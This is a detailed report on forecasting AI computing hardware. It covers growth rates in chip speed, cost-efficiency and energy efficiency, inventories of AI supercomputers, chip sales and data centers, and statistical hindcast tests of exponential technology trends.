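Researchers estimate chip trends by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of a quantity against release date. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) did this for 47 chips that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues did the same for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. The brackets in the table show 90% intervals, some of them converted from doubling times.

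| Quantity | Source | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, without matrix units | Epoch AI, 2023 | 1.35× (1.31–1.39) |
| 16-bit speed, without matrix units | Epoch AI, latest | 1.36× |
| 32-bit speed, with matrix units | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.51× |
| 16-bit speed, with matrix units | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.62× |
| Speed per dollar, 32-bit | Epoch AI, 2023 | 1.39× (1.27–1.54) |
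| Speed per dollar, adjusted for precision | Epoch AI, latest | 1.49× (1.36–1.66) |
| Speed per watt, 32-bit | Epoch AI, 2023 | 1.26× (1.23–1.29) |
| Memory bandwidth | Epoch AI, 2023 | 1.19× (1.15–1.26) |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.23× |

The two research groups disagree about 16-bit speed by far more than sampling error can explain, because they treat matrix units differently. Epoch AI fits its line to ordinary arithmetic circuits and reports the gain from matrix units separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of the matrix units as soon as a chip has them. For the years before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits, they use the 32-bit speed. They argue that reporting the matrix units separately understates progress, since AI developers use them.

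They also estimate that 16-bit circuits and matrix units together raised speed about tenfold around 2016 and 2017. If the chips are spread evenly over the 18-year series, a tenfold step near the middle multiplies the fitted annual growth factor by about 1.2. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.2 gives roughly the 1.62× a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Both rates therefore describe the same history, and the choice between them depends on whether another such step is coming. AMD's record suggests that the step was a one-time gain that other designers could copy. In 2017 AMD's best chip had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's, but by 2025, after adding matrix units, AMD was 12% ahead.

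Epoch AI's latest estimate of speed per dollar covers 24 chips sold between 2023 and 2025 and weights each by the money buyers spent on it, so a rarely bought chip has less influence than an H100. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide doesn't raise a chip's score. Speed per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, but it grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who had projected the 6% rate forward from mid-2024 would have expected about half the speed per dollar that buyers got at the end of 2025.

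Prices also reflect profit margins. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, so much of the gap is probably Nvidia's profit. If competition cut that profit, performance per dollar would jump with no change in the chips. The long-run trend still seems to hold, since the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out at about 1.5× a year.

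Speed per watt matters most to whoever supplies the electricity. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a higher rate than the 1.26× in the table because it follows the leading chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 1.55× for the best Nvidia chip of each year at 16 bits, and that figure again includes the step to matrix units.

The same chips have become slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 measures. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip peaked with the H100 in 2022, and its B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's best chip of that year is 63 times as fast at this arithmetic. Laboratories that run simulations can therefore no longer count on the AI market to produce faster 64-bit machines for them, at least from Nvidia.

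### The distance to physical limits

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when chips would stop improving. Their model relates a GPU's speed to the size of its transistors and its number of cores, then projects those features forward until a transistor is about as small as a silicon atom. They concluded that gains would become much harder around the mid-2030s, and put the ceiling for 32-bit speed between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

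Chips released since have reached the bottom of that range. AMD's MI325X, released in October 2024, does 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about where the 1.35× trend leads from the best chip in Epoch AI's 2023 study. Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly. The H100 does 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s and the Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, does 8 × 10^13. That is a factor of 1.2 in three years, compared with 2.5 on the trend. Nvidia gave the chip space to matrix units instead, so the small gain isn't evidence that it hit a physical limit early. The H100's matrix units already did nearly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. The model may well be right about ordinary 32-bit circuits, but Nvidia has largely stopped trying to improve them.

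Energy is a better basis for a limit, because every operation uses some, whatever the format. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit and adds realistic energy use for switching, wiring and leakage. Its central estimate of the limit for today's kind of transistor is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The B300 does about 1.4 × 10^16 such operations a second at 1,100 watts, or 1.3 × 10^13 per joule, which is about 370 times below the limit. If efficiency kept improving by 1.4× a year, chips would reach the limit in about 18 years, too late to constrain a plan for 2030. Progress could still slow before then, since part of the 1.4× rate came from gains from matrix units and narrow formats that designers have mostly used up.

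### Why peak speed can mislead

All these speeds are peaks, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.33 a year, equivalent to about seventeenfold in a decade.

Memory bandwidth can severely limit inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters, its internal numbers, from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the parameters takes 27, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time.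 The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. In this example, keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 500 simultaneous requests.

Agents make that remedy harder to apply. For each session, the system stores intermediate results about everything the model has read so far, and users with different histories can't share all of them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, says long sessions fill the fast memory beside the chip, so operators have to move data to slower memory and between machines. The number of sessions a system can run then depends on how much memory it has and how quickly its chips can exchange data.

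Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes account of both, unlike the H100-equivalent. Agentic capacity grew 4.6× in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×, so the average unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. Although bandwidth has long lagged behind arithmetic, this gain probably came from the shift to systems such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips closely enough to pool their memory. Older servers linked eight.

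Nvidia's own measurements support this, though Nvidia sells the chips. It claims that a GB300 rack handles up to 15 times as much agentic coding work per megawatt as an H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. The newer chip's 8-bit peak is only about 2.3 times as high. The gain differs fivefold between two models on the same hardware, so no single index can be exact. Epoch AI's 4.6× also covers just one year, in which a new generation of chips spread, so it would be rash to project it forward. But anyone who estimated the supply of AI agents from peak speed alone would have been wrong by a factor of 1.8 within a year, which is a larger error than misjudging the chip trend usually causes in three years.

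### How predictable speed per chip is

Chip speed is one of the steadiest trends in hardware when the number format and kind of circuit are fixed. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed had doubled every 2.3 years for nearly two decades. Its interval for AI chips implies growth of 2.9 to 3.7 times over four years, a range narrow enough for most buyers to plan around. Memory bandwidth may be steadier still. The two datasets cover different periods and selections of chips, but their estimates of bandwidth growth are close, at 1.19× and 1.23× a year, probably because the unit of measurement has stayed the same.

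The speed that AI developers can use is harder to forecast because it depends on which number formats and circuits they will use. Over four years, growth of 1.36× a year multiplies speed by 3.4, and growth of 1.62× multiplies it by 6.9. Nvidia's record on 32-bit speed since 2022 shows that even the narrow interval fails once a designer stops prioritizing the quantity being forecast. Timing adds further error over short periods because most of the gain arrives with new generations of chips. For example, Google's suppliers moved to a more powerful TPU in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs that quarter, with twice the total computing power, so average speed per chip rose by about a fifth in three months.

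Chip speed is probably easier to predict than the amount of new capacity, whose growth fell from 6× a year to 2.5× within about a year. Forecasters can look up the specifications of announced chips, and the physical limits are far enough away to ignore for most purchases. For a plan that covers several years, speed per watt at a stated precision is safer to project than speed per chip, because adding another die to the package does not inflate it.

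Better chips also account for only part of the growth in AI computing. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a summary of a talk by Dally, demand for computing grew ten-millionfold while a single GPU became 5,000 times faster. AI developers could meet the remaining factor of 2,000 only by using more chips.

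## Inventories of AI chips, clusters and data centers

Companies publish little about how many AI chips they own. Running HPL, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers on the Top500 list, takes a machine away from paying work, and Pilz and colleagues suspect that companies also stay vague so that competitors can't judge their plans. Outside researchers therefore count AI hardware indirectly, by collecting public reports of individual machines, working out chip sales from company accounts, or estimating the size of data centers from satellite images and building permits.

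| | Machines | Chip sales | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Announcements, news, TOP500 | Company accounts | Satellite images, permits |
| Share of world capacity covered | 10–20% (March 2025) | Nearly all | 44% (September 2026) |
| Quantity that grew | Leading machines | Capacity sold per quarter | Largest single site |
| Growth per year | 2.5× (2019–2025) | 2.5× (since 2024) | 3.3× (since August 2024) |

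The two rates of 2.5× match by coincidence. One covers the leading machines over six years, and the other covers worldwide purchases over less than three years.

### Machines counted one by one

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They had a language model extract names and chip counts from the results, then checked each candidate by hand. To estimate growth rates, they fitted a separate line to each quantity, using the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

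| Quantity, leading machines | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

Speed per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, close to the long-run rate for individual chips. The rest of the growth in speed came from owners nearly doubling their spending every year. Speed per chip rose faster than in the general chip datasets, probably because the leading machines contain the newest chips.

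The speed of machines entering the top ten grew 2.5× a year, but the speed of the fastest machine grew only 1.9× a year. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led at the start of 2019, and Colossus, which led in March 2025, was about 57 times as fast. The line fitted to the top-ten entrants leaves out Summit because it started up in 2018, and most of the machines that joined the top ten over the next few years were much slower. The researchers also found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, but had too little data from those years to include them. A line that started two years earlier would probably be flatter.

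The record rose in jumps, as it does in the TOP500. It grew sevenfold between June 2019 and June 2024, or 1.5× a year, and then eightfold in the following nine months. Anyone extrapolating from the record alone would have badly underestimated Colossus, whereas the trend line for the top ten was already rising steeply.

The list's main weakness is its coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. The American, Chinese and EU machines on the list added up to about a million H100-equivalents in March 2025. Quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's later sales database imply that manufacturers had sold roughly 6.5 million by the end of 2024, so coverage of about 15% looks right.

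Low coverage distorts a growth rate less than a total, provided that the list includes the largest machines, but it may have missed some. The largest on the list in June 2024 is a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s. In Epoch AI's later inventory of sites, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, has 80,000 H100-equivalents by 11 August of that year, so it was probably already ahead of Meta's cluster in June. Google uses its own chips and says little about where they are, so the list could have missed it. The comparison is not exact, because a campus can hold several separate machines.

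### From public laboratories to companies

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power on the list in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Private companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The actual change was probably larger, because many companies, unlike public laboratories, don't announce their machines.

The leading company machines grew by 2.7× a year and the leading public ones by 1.9×, a difference that Pilz and colleagues find statistically significant. By March 2025 El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. Large companies also build dozens of such machines, both to train models and to serve users.

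Ownership among companies has also become more concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

This change makes the older supercomputing record less useful for forecasting AI machines. Public laboratories had stable budgets, which kept the TOP500's total on trend for years after the smaller machines had slowed. Company spending can grow much faster than a public budget, because capable models attract users and investors, whose money pays for larger machines, but it can also fall faster if revenue disappoints. Pilz and colleagues say continued growth depends on AI earning enough to justify the investment, and six years of rising spending don't show what would happen if it earned less.

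### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their growth rates from Colossus to 2030. They round the results heavily.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 200,000 | 500,000 | 3 million | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

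The projection for June 2026 appears to apply one year of growth to a fifteen-month span, so it is a little lower than the trend implies. At 2.5× a year, the leading machine would have had about 630,000 H100-equivalents by then.

The single numbers for 2030 also leave out the uncertainty in the growth rates. Five years of growth at the low and high ends of the interval for speed gives 16 million and 29 million H100-equivalents. The interval for power is much wider, so the same calculation gives 3 GW and 15 GW, a range that a power company would struggle to plan for.

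To judge whether the industry could make two million chips for one machine, the researchers compared that number with projected output in 2030. They assumed that output would start at 2 to 4.5 million chips a year and grow by 1.3× to 2× annually, reaching 7.4 to 144 million. The machine would then take 1% to 27% of a year's production. Little can be concluded from such a wide range, except that chip production would probably not prevent the machine from being built. Epoch AI's sales estimates have since narrowed the starting range, putting Nvidia's 2024 sales at about 3.8 million chips.

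The building would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion for hardware. Pilz and colleagues thought that developers could get both the chips and the money, given what companies had already announced, but that 9 GW at one location would be very hard to secure. They expected developers to spread training over several sites instead. If that happens, the largest single machine could fall below the trend while the computing power available for training stays on it.

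### Chip sales from company accounts

Counting chip sales covers far more of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The database draws on earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. When it opened in January 2026, its estimate of cumulative capacity was above 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips would draw more than 10 GW, not counting the rest of their servers or cooling.

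Nvidia reports its revenue from data centers but not how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip types, partly using remarks by Nvidia executives. For example, it assigns about 20% of revenue through late 2023 to the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia made for China. It then divides each share by an estimated price to estimate the number of chips. For the last quarter of 2023, its database lists about 422,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or $10.6 billion. If buyers paid $30,000, the same revenue would correspond to 352,000 chips, slightly below the published 90% interval of 356,000 to 501,000.

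The evidence for other designers is weaker. Google's estimates rest on the accounts of Broadcom, which helps to make its TPUs. Huawei's are round guesses of 100,000 chips of one type each quarter, with a warning not to take the intervals too literally. Amazon's come mainly from two pieces of evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centers Amazon built for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use, which gives a total of 2.6 million. If the two sites held 40% of the chips, the total would be 3.25 million.

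The estimate for the two sites is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's site data from June 2026, Amazon's two operating campuses for Anthropic had about 680,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year. At the sales database's conversion rate, that is about a million Trainium2 chips, a quarter fewer than the documentation assumes. The discrepancy is small next to the world total, but the sales and site inventories are not fully independent, so an error in estimating what the buildings hold would affect both.

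### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity available worldwide had grown by 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity had grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Because the first figure is for total capacity and the second is for new capacity over a different period, the two do not establish that growth slowed during 2026.

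This report earlier applied the 3.3× rate to all AI chips in place worldwide, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the line to the computing power sold each quarter. Both rates therefore describe growth in additions, although the January headline was about the total. Summing the database's quarterly estimates for Nvidia shows how much that growth changed.

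| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold by Nvidia | Multiple of the same quarter a year before |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 | 3.0 |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6 |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8 |
| Q1 2024 | 571,000 | 6.2 |
| Q2 2024 | 682,000 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4 |

Growth slowed sharply in the first three quarters of 2024, more than a year before the January estimate was published. The January trend line included the surge of 2023 and the October line started after it, so the two estimates could differ even if growth did not change between the publications.

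The surge raises the growth rate fitted to the longer period, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's sales were almost flat from the second quarter of 2022 to the fourth. If sales stay flat for a year, rise sixfold in the next and then grow by 2.5× a year for two more, a single trend line fitted to all four years gives a growth rate of about 2.9× a year. The database also has no entries for AMD, Huawei and Amazon before the first quarter of 2024, when they add a third to the combined sales of Nvidia and Google. If the January fit used the entries as they stand, that jump would raise the fitted rate to about 3.3×. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for the January rate, which excludes the rate at which sales had been growing for two years.

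The surge looks less exceptional when sales are split into the number of chips and their average speed.

| Nvidia's sales | Computing power | Number of chips | Average speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.8× | 2.7× | 2.2× |
| Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.4× | 2.7× | 0.9× |

The number of chips rose by 2.7× in both years. In the first year, buyers also switched from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast. In the second year, the average speed fell slightly because Nvidia began selling the slower H20 in China. A dip in sales at the end of 2022 slightly inflated the 2023 figure for unit growth. Still, on these estimates, most of the difference between the two years came from the change of chip generation.

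This makes it hard to tell whether growth slowed again in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that it did, but they are not statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July, so an apparent slowdown could just be a pause between generations. Google's hardware, meanwhile, grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about eleven times Google's figure for the same quarter of 2024.

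A longer record suggests that 2.5× a year is close to normal. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown by 2.3× a year since 2019. The growth rate of the total for all five designers is also moving towards that of new sales. The total tripled in 2025, and its growth has slowed since if the 2.6× growth in 8-bit capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 describes the whole stock. For a plan covering several years, 2.5× is therefore a better starting rate than 3.3×. Forecasters who check this rate should compare periods that contain a full chip generation.

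### Satellite images and permits

Sales figures don't show where the chips went, but the largest data centers are difficult to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI look for sites in company announcements, news reports and social media, then study satellite images, permits and company documents. If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, they estimate the site's electricity demand by multiplying that number by the power a server draws per chip. Otherwise, they usually estimate it from the cooling equipment visible outside, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. They then estimate computing power from the electricity demand and the efficiency of the chips the owner most likely installed.

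The last step can introduce a large error. Colossus drew about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A site that drew the same power but used chips a third more efficient would have about 270,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above. Epoch AI expects four out of five estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power and within three months of the true opening date. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

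Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's computing power in late 2025. Coverage reached 26% in March 2026 and 44%, at 86 sites, by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Comparing the inventory's totals at different dates would greatly overstate growth, because many of the added sites were buildings that the researchers had only just found. The table behind the June 2026 estimate also contains a leftover test entry that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site, so summing the table counts that site twice unless the entry is removed.

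Incomplete coverage affects the figures for the largest site less, because the researchers looked for the biggest sites first. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The record for electrical power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second implies that energy efficiency improved 1.4× a year, close to the 1.34× that Pilz and colleagues measured for the leading machines.

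The seven-month figure is uncertain because it comes from about ten records over less than two years. To test the effect of possible estimation errors, Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates a thousand times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. The growth rate also depends on the start date. It was 3.2× a year from the first Colossus, which had 100,000 chips in September 2024, to the record of May 2026, but about 2.9× a year if measured from Colossus's expansion to 200,000 chips in February 2025.

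### Testing the 2025 trend

Pilz and colleagues stopped collecting data in early 2025, so later records can test their trend. If a machine with 200,000 H100-equivalents on 1 March 2025 grows by 2.5× a year, the forecast after t years is

200,000 × 2.5^t

The next table compares this forecast with each later record in Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Largest site | Forecast | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
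| 23 June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 266,000 | 300,000 | +13% |
| 14 October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 353,000 | 370,000 | +5% |
| 23 December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 421,000 | 470,000 | +12% |
| 27 February 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 497,000 | 490,000 | –1% |
| 23 March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 528,000 | 690,000 | +31% |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 623,000 | 760,000 | +22% |

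The trend predicted the record well for fifteen months. By late May the record was 22% above the trend, which is within the likely error of the site estimates, and the largest site was less than three months ahead of the trend. The record is above the range of 590,000 to 685,000 that the interval for the growth rate implies, but that interval covers only the average slope, and a single record can lie well off the line.

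Part of the gap may come from how the largest site is chosen. By May 2026 several sites were close in size, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. This bias was much smaller for Colossus because its owner disclosed the number of chips. The bias therefore probably makes growth since March 2025 look somewhat faster than it was.

The forecast also counts 16-bit speed, while the site data count 8-bit speed. This makes little difference here, because Nvidia's newer chips, like the H100, do about twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so their speed relative to an H100 is almost the same in either format. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of company machines, measured in their fastest format, grew 3.0× a year. That rate would have given 780,000, an error of under 3%. But it includes the gain from the arrival of 8-bit circuits, which Colossus already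 had, so its better result is probably luck.

The forecasts for power and cost were less accurate. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, the largest site until Prometheus overtook it, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW and $35 billion in capital costs. If buildings cost $10 billion per gigawatt, as Pilz and colleagues assume, about $24 billion of that would be hardware.

| Quantity | Colossus, March 2025 | Forecast, late May 2026 | Observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
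|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 620,000 | 760,000 (Prometheus) | 1.2 |
| Power | 300 MW | 710 MW | 1,100 MW (New Carlisle) | 1.5 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion (New Carlisle) | 1.5 |

The difference arises because Amazon filled New Carlisle with its own Trainium2 chips rather than Nvidia's latest, and made up for their lower efficiency with more electricity. The site has about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly fewer than the 670 at Colossus, although the trend implied a gain of a third in a year. A forecaster could predict the largest site's computing power quite well and still be wrong by half about its electricity needs. The cost comparison is rougher, since Pilz and colleagues think their cost figures could be wrong by a factor of three.

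By November 2026 the power forecast had become more accurate, because the record had risen more slowly. The trend implied 965 MW, including cooling and losses in the building. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the power for computing equipment. It puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW, 7% above the forecast before adjusting for this difference, and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. The ranking's usual allowance for cooling and losses is 1.2 times the equipment's power at a hyperscaler and 1.4 times elsewhere. This raises New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 to about 1,320 MW, which are 29% and 37% above the forecast. Colossus 2 would therefore rank first on total power.

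### Checking the inventories against each other

The sales and site inventories are largely consistent on how concentrated AI hardware is. In September 2024, Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 3.6 million between early 2022 and mid-2024, so, allowing three months for installation, Colossus held just under 3% of the world's running capacity. In March 2026, New Carlisle had 690,000, or 3.4% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. The largest site has therefore grown roughly in step with the total stock. The record for a single site doubled in seven months, while quarterly sales took nine, because a site accumulates chips and the total stock was still growing faster than new sales.

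The inventories differ more in what they count as one machine. Pilz and colleagues require a contiguous campus that can train a large model. In Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a site can consist of buildings up to about 10 km apart, whether or not they are networked. One site may therefore be several machines under the narrower definition. Part of the difference between 2.5× and 3.3× could come from companies putting more separate machines at one site.

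### Why capacity does not fix the size of a training run

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long various amounts of hardware would need to repeat it, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit performance.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 72 days |
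| Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 19 days |
| All AI chips running in March 2026 | 20.2 million | 17 hours |

The last row is hypothetical, since nobody could connect all those chips, but it shows that the world's total capacity puts almost no limit on a single run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines of 2019–2025 consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known runs required. Developers also need hardware for experiments and for serving users. Several customers often share a site, as Microsoft and OpenAI do at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

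The size of one site isn't a firm upper limit either, because a developer can connect several sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 each across more than one machine. Epoch AI says that connecting campuses this way is uncommon so far, and that developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

To go from the world's capacity to a training run, a forecaster has to estimate two more shares:

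training compute = world capacity × developer's share × share used for one run × share of peak achieved × duration

If a developer controlled 10% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents and used a fifth of them for a 100-day training run, the run would take about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times as much as training Grok 4 took. If each of those two shares could be as low as half or as high as double the assumed value, the total could be between a quarter and four times this estimate. That range is wider than the uncertainty in the number of chips sold.

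The shares also change over time. OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year, faster than the world's. Its largest runs could therefore have grown faster than the world's capacity even if it kept dividing its hardware among uses in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the first estimates in this series of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but they are too recent to show how steady that division is.

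## Statistical tests of how well exponential trends forecast technology

The 2.5× trend predicted the size of the largest AI site well for fifteen months, but a single success could be luck. Researchers can judge a forecasting rule better by testing it many times on technologies whose later history they know. In each test, called a hindcast, they pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to then, and measure how far it missed. Fitting a line to the full series is a much weaker test because the later years help determine the line.

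### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, among them transistors, hard disks, solar panels, polyester fiber and Japanese beer. From every possible starting year, they forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. Each forecast used only the six years of data up to its starting year, because many series had just 15 or 20 points and a short window left more years to test.

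They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

When a cost changes by a constant factor each year, its logarithm changes in equal steps. The average step is the drift, and a year's shock is the difference between that year's step and the drift. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly steps. Each forecast started from the latest cost and repeated the average step of the past few years.

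Shocks in a random walk are permanent, whereas a forecaster who fits a straight line assumes that cost will return to the line after an unusual year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. Permanent shocks also seem more realistic for AI hardware, since a company that has just doubled its purchases will probably plan next year's purchases from the new level.

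Costs fluctuate much more in some technologies than in others, so the researchers divided each error by the technology's K before pooling the results. They then checked whether errors grew with the horizon as the theory predicts. Forecasts with overlapping windows are not independent, so they also ran the procedure on thousands of artificial datasets to see how much scatter to expect. After one correction, the theory matched the errors at nearly all horizons from one to twenty years.

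### Why errors grow with the horizon

A forecast made τ years ahead can miss for two reasons. One is that new shocks occur every year. If the shocks are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so τ years of shocks, each with standard deviation K, contribute K² × τ to the variance of the forecast error.

The other reason is that the forecaster doesn't know the true drift. Averaging m past yearly changes gives an estimate with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats any error in this estimate every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large, or K² × τ²/m. Adding the two parts gives

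variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

New shocks and a misjudged growth rate contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecaster looks as many years ahead as the data reach back. Further ahead, the misjudged rate contributes more. More data would reduce only the error from misjudging the rate. Because shocks accumulate, even a forecaster who knew the true rate exactly would make larger errors the further ahead they looked.

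If, for example, m is 6, about the length of the record for AI supercomputers, and K is 0.2 in powers of ten, growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.2 × √(1 + 1/6) = 0.216 after one year, a factor of 1.6, and 0.2 × √(4 + 16/6) = 0.516 after four years, a factor of 3.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of forecasts will miss by less than these factors.

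In the hindcasts, the average squared error was about twice what this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. In their corrected model, each yearly change contains a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. A θ of 0.63 fits the errors best, and the variance becomes

K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

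With θ at zero, this is the simple formula again. The table applies both to the example.

| Horizon | Simple formula | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 3 years | 2.7× | 3.4× |
| 4 years | 3.3× | 4.5× |
| 10 years | 11× | 23× |

The correction makes almost no difference one year ahead, because K already measures the size of a single year's change. It matters over longer periods, when several shocks in the same direction can add up.

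The right θ for computer hardware is uncertain. Separate estimates for each technology average about 0.25, too low to explain the pooled errors. The estimates for transistors and memory chips are 0.19 and 0.14, and the one for hard disks is slightly negative. But each estimate uses at most a few decades of yearly data, so it's safer to treat the two columns as a range.

Estimating K from the same few years adds another source of error. With six yearly changes, this error widens the 90% interval from 1.6 standard deviations on either side to 2.0.

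### How volatile computer hardware is

The example depends heavily on the value of K, which Farmer and Lafond give in natural logarithms. The next table converts it to powers of ten. The other values are rough calculations from figures on supercomputers and AI chips.

| Series | Growth per year | K |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 1.6× | 0.10 |
| Hard disk capacity per dollar | 1.8× | 0.14 |
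| Memory (DRAM) per dollar | 1.6× | 0.17 |
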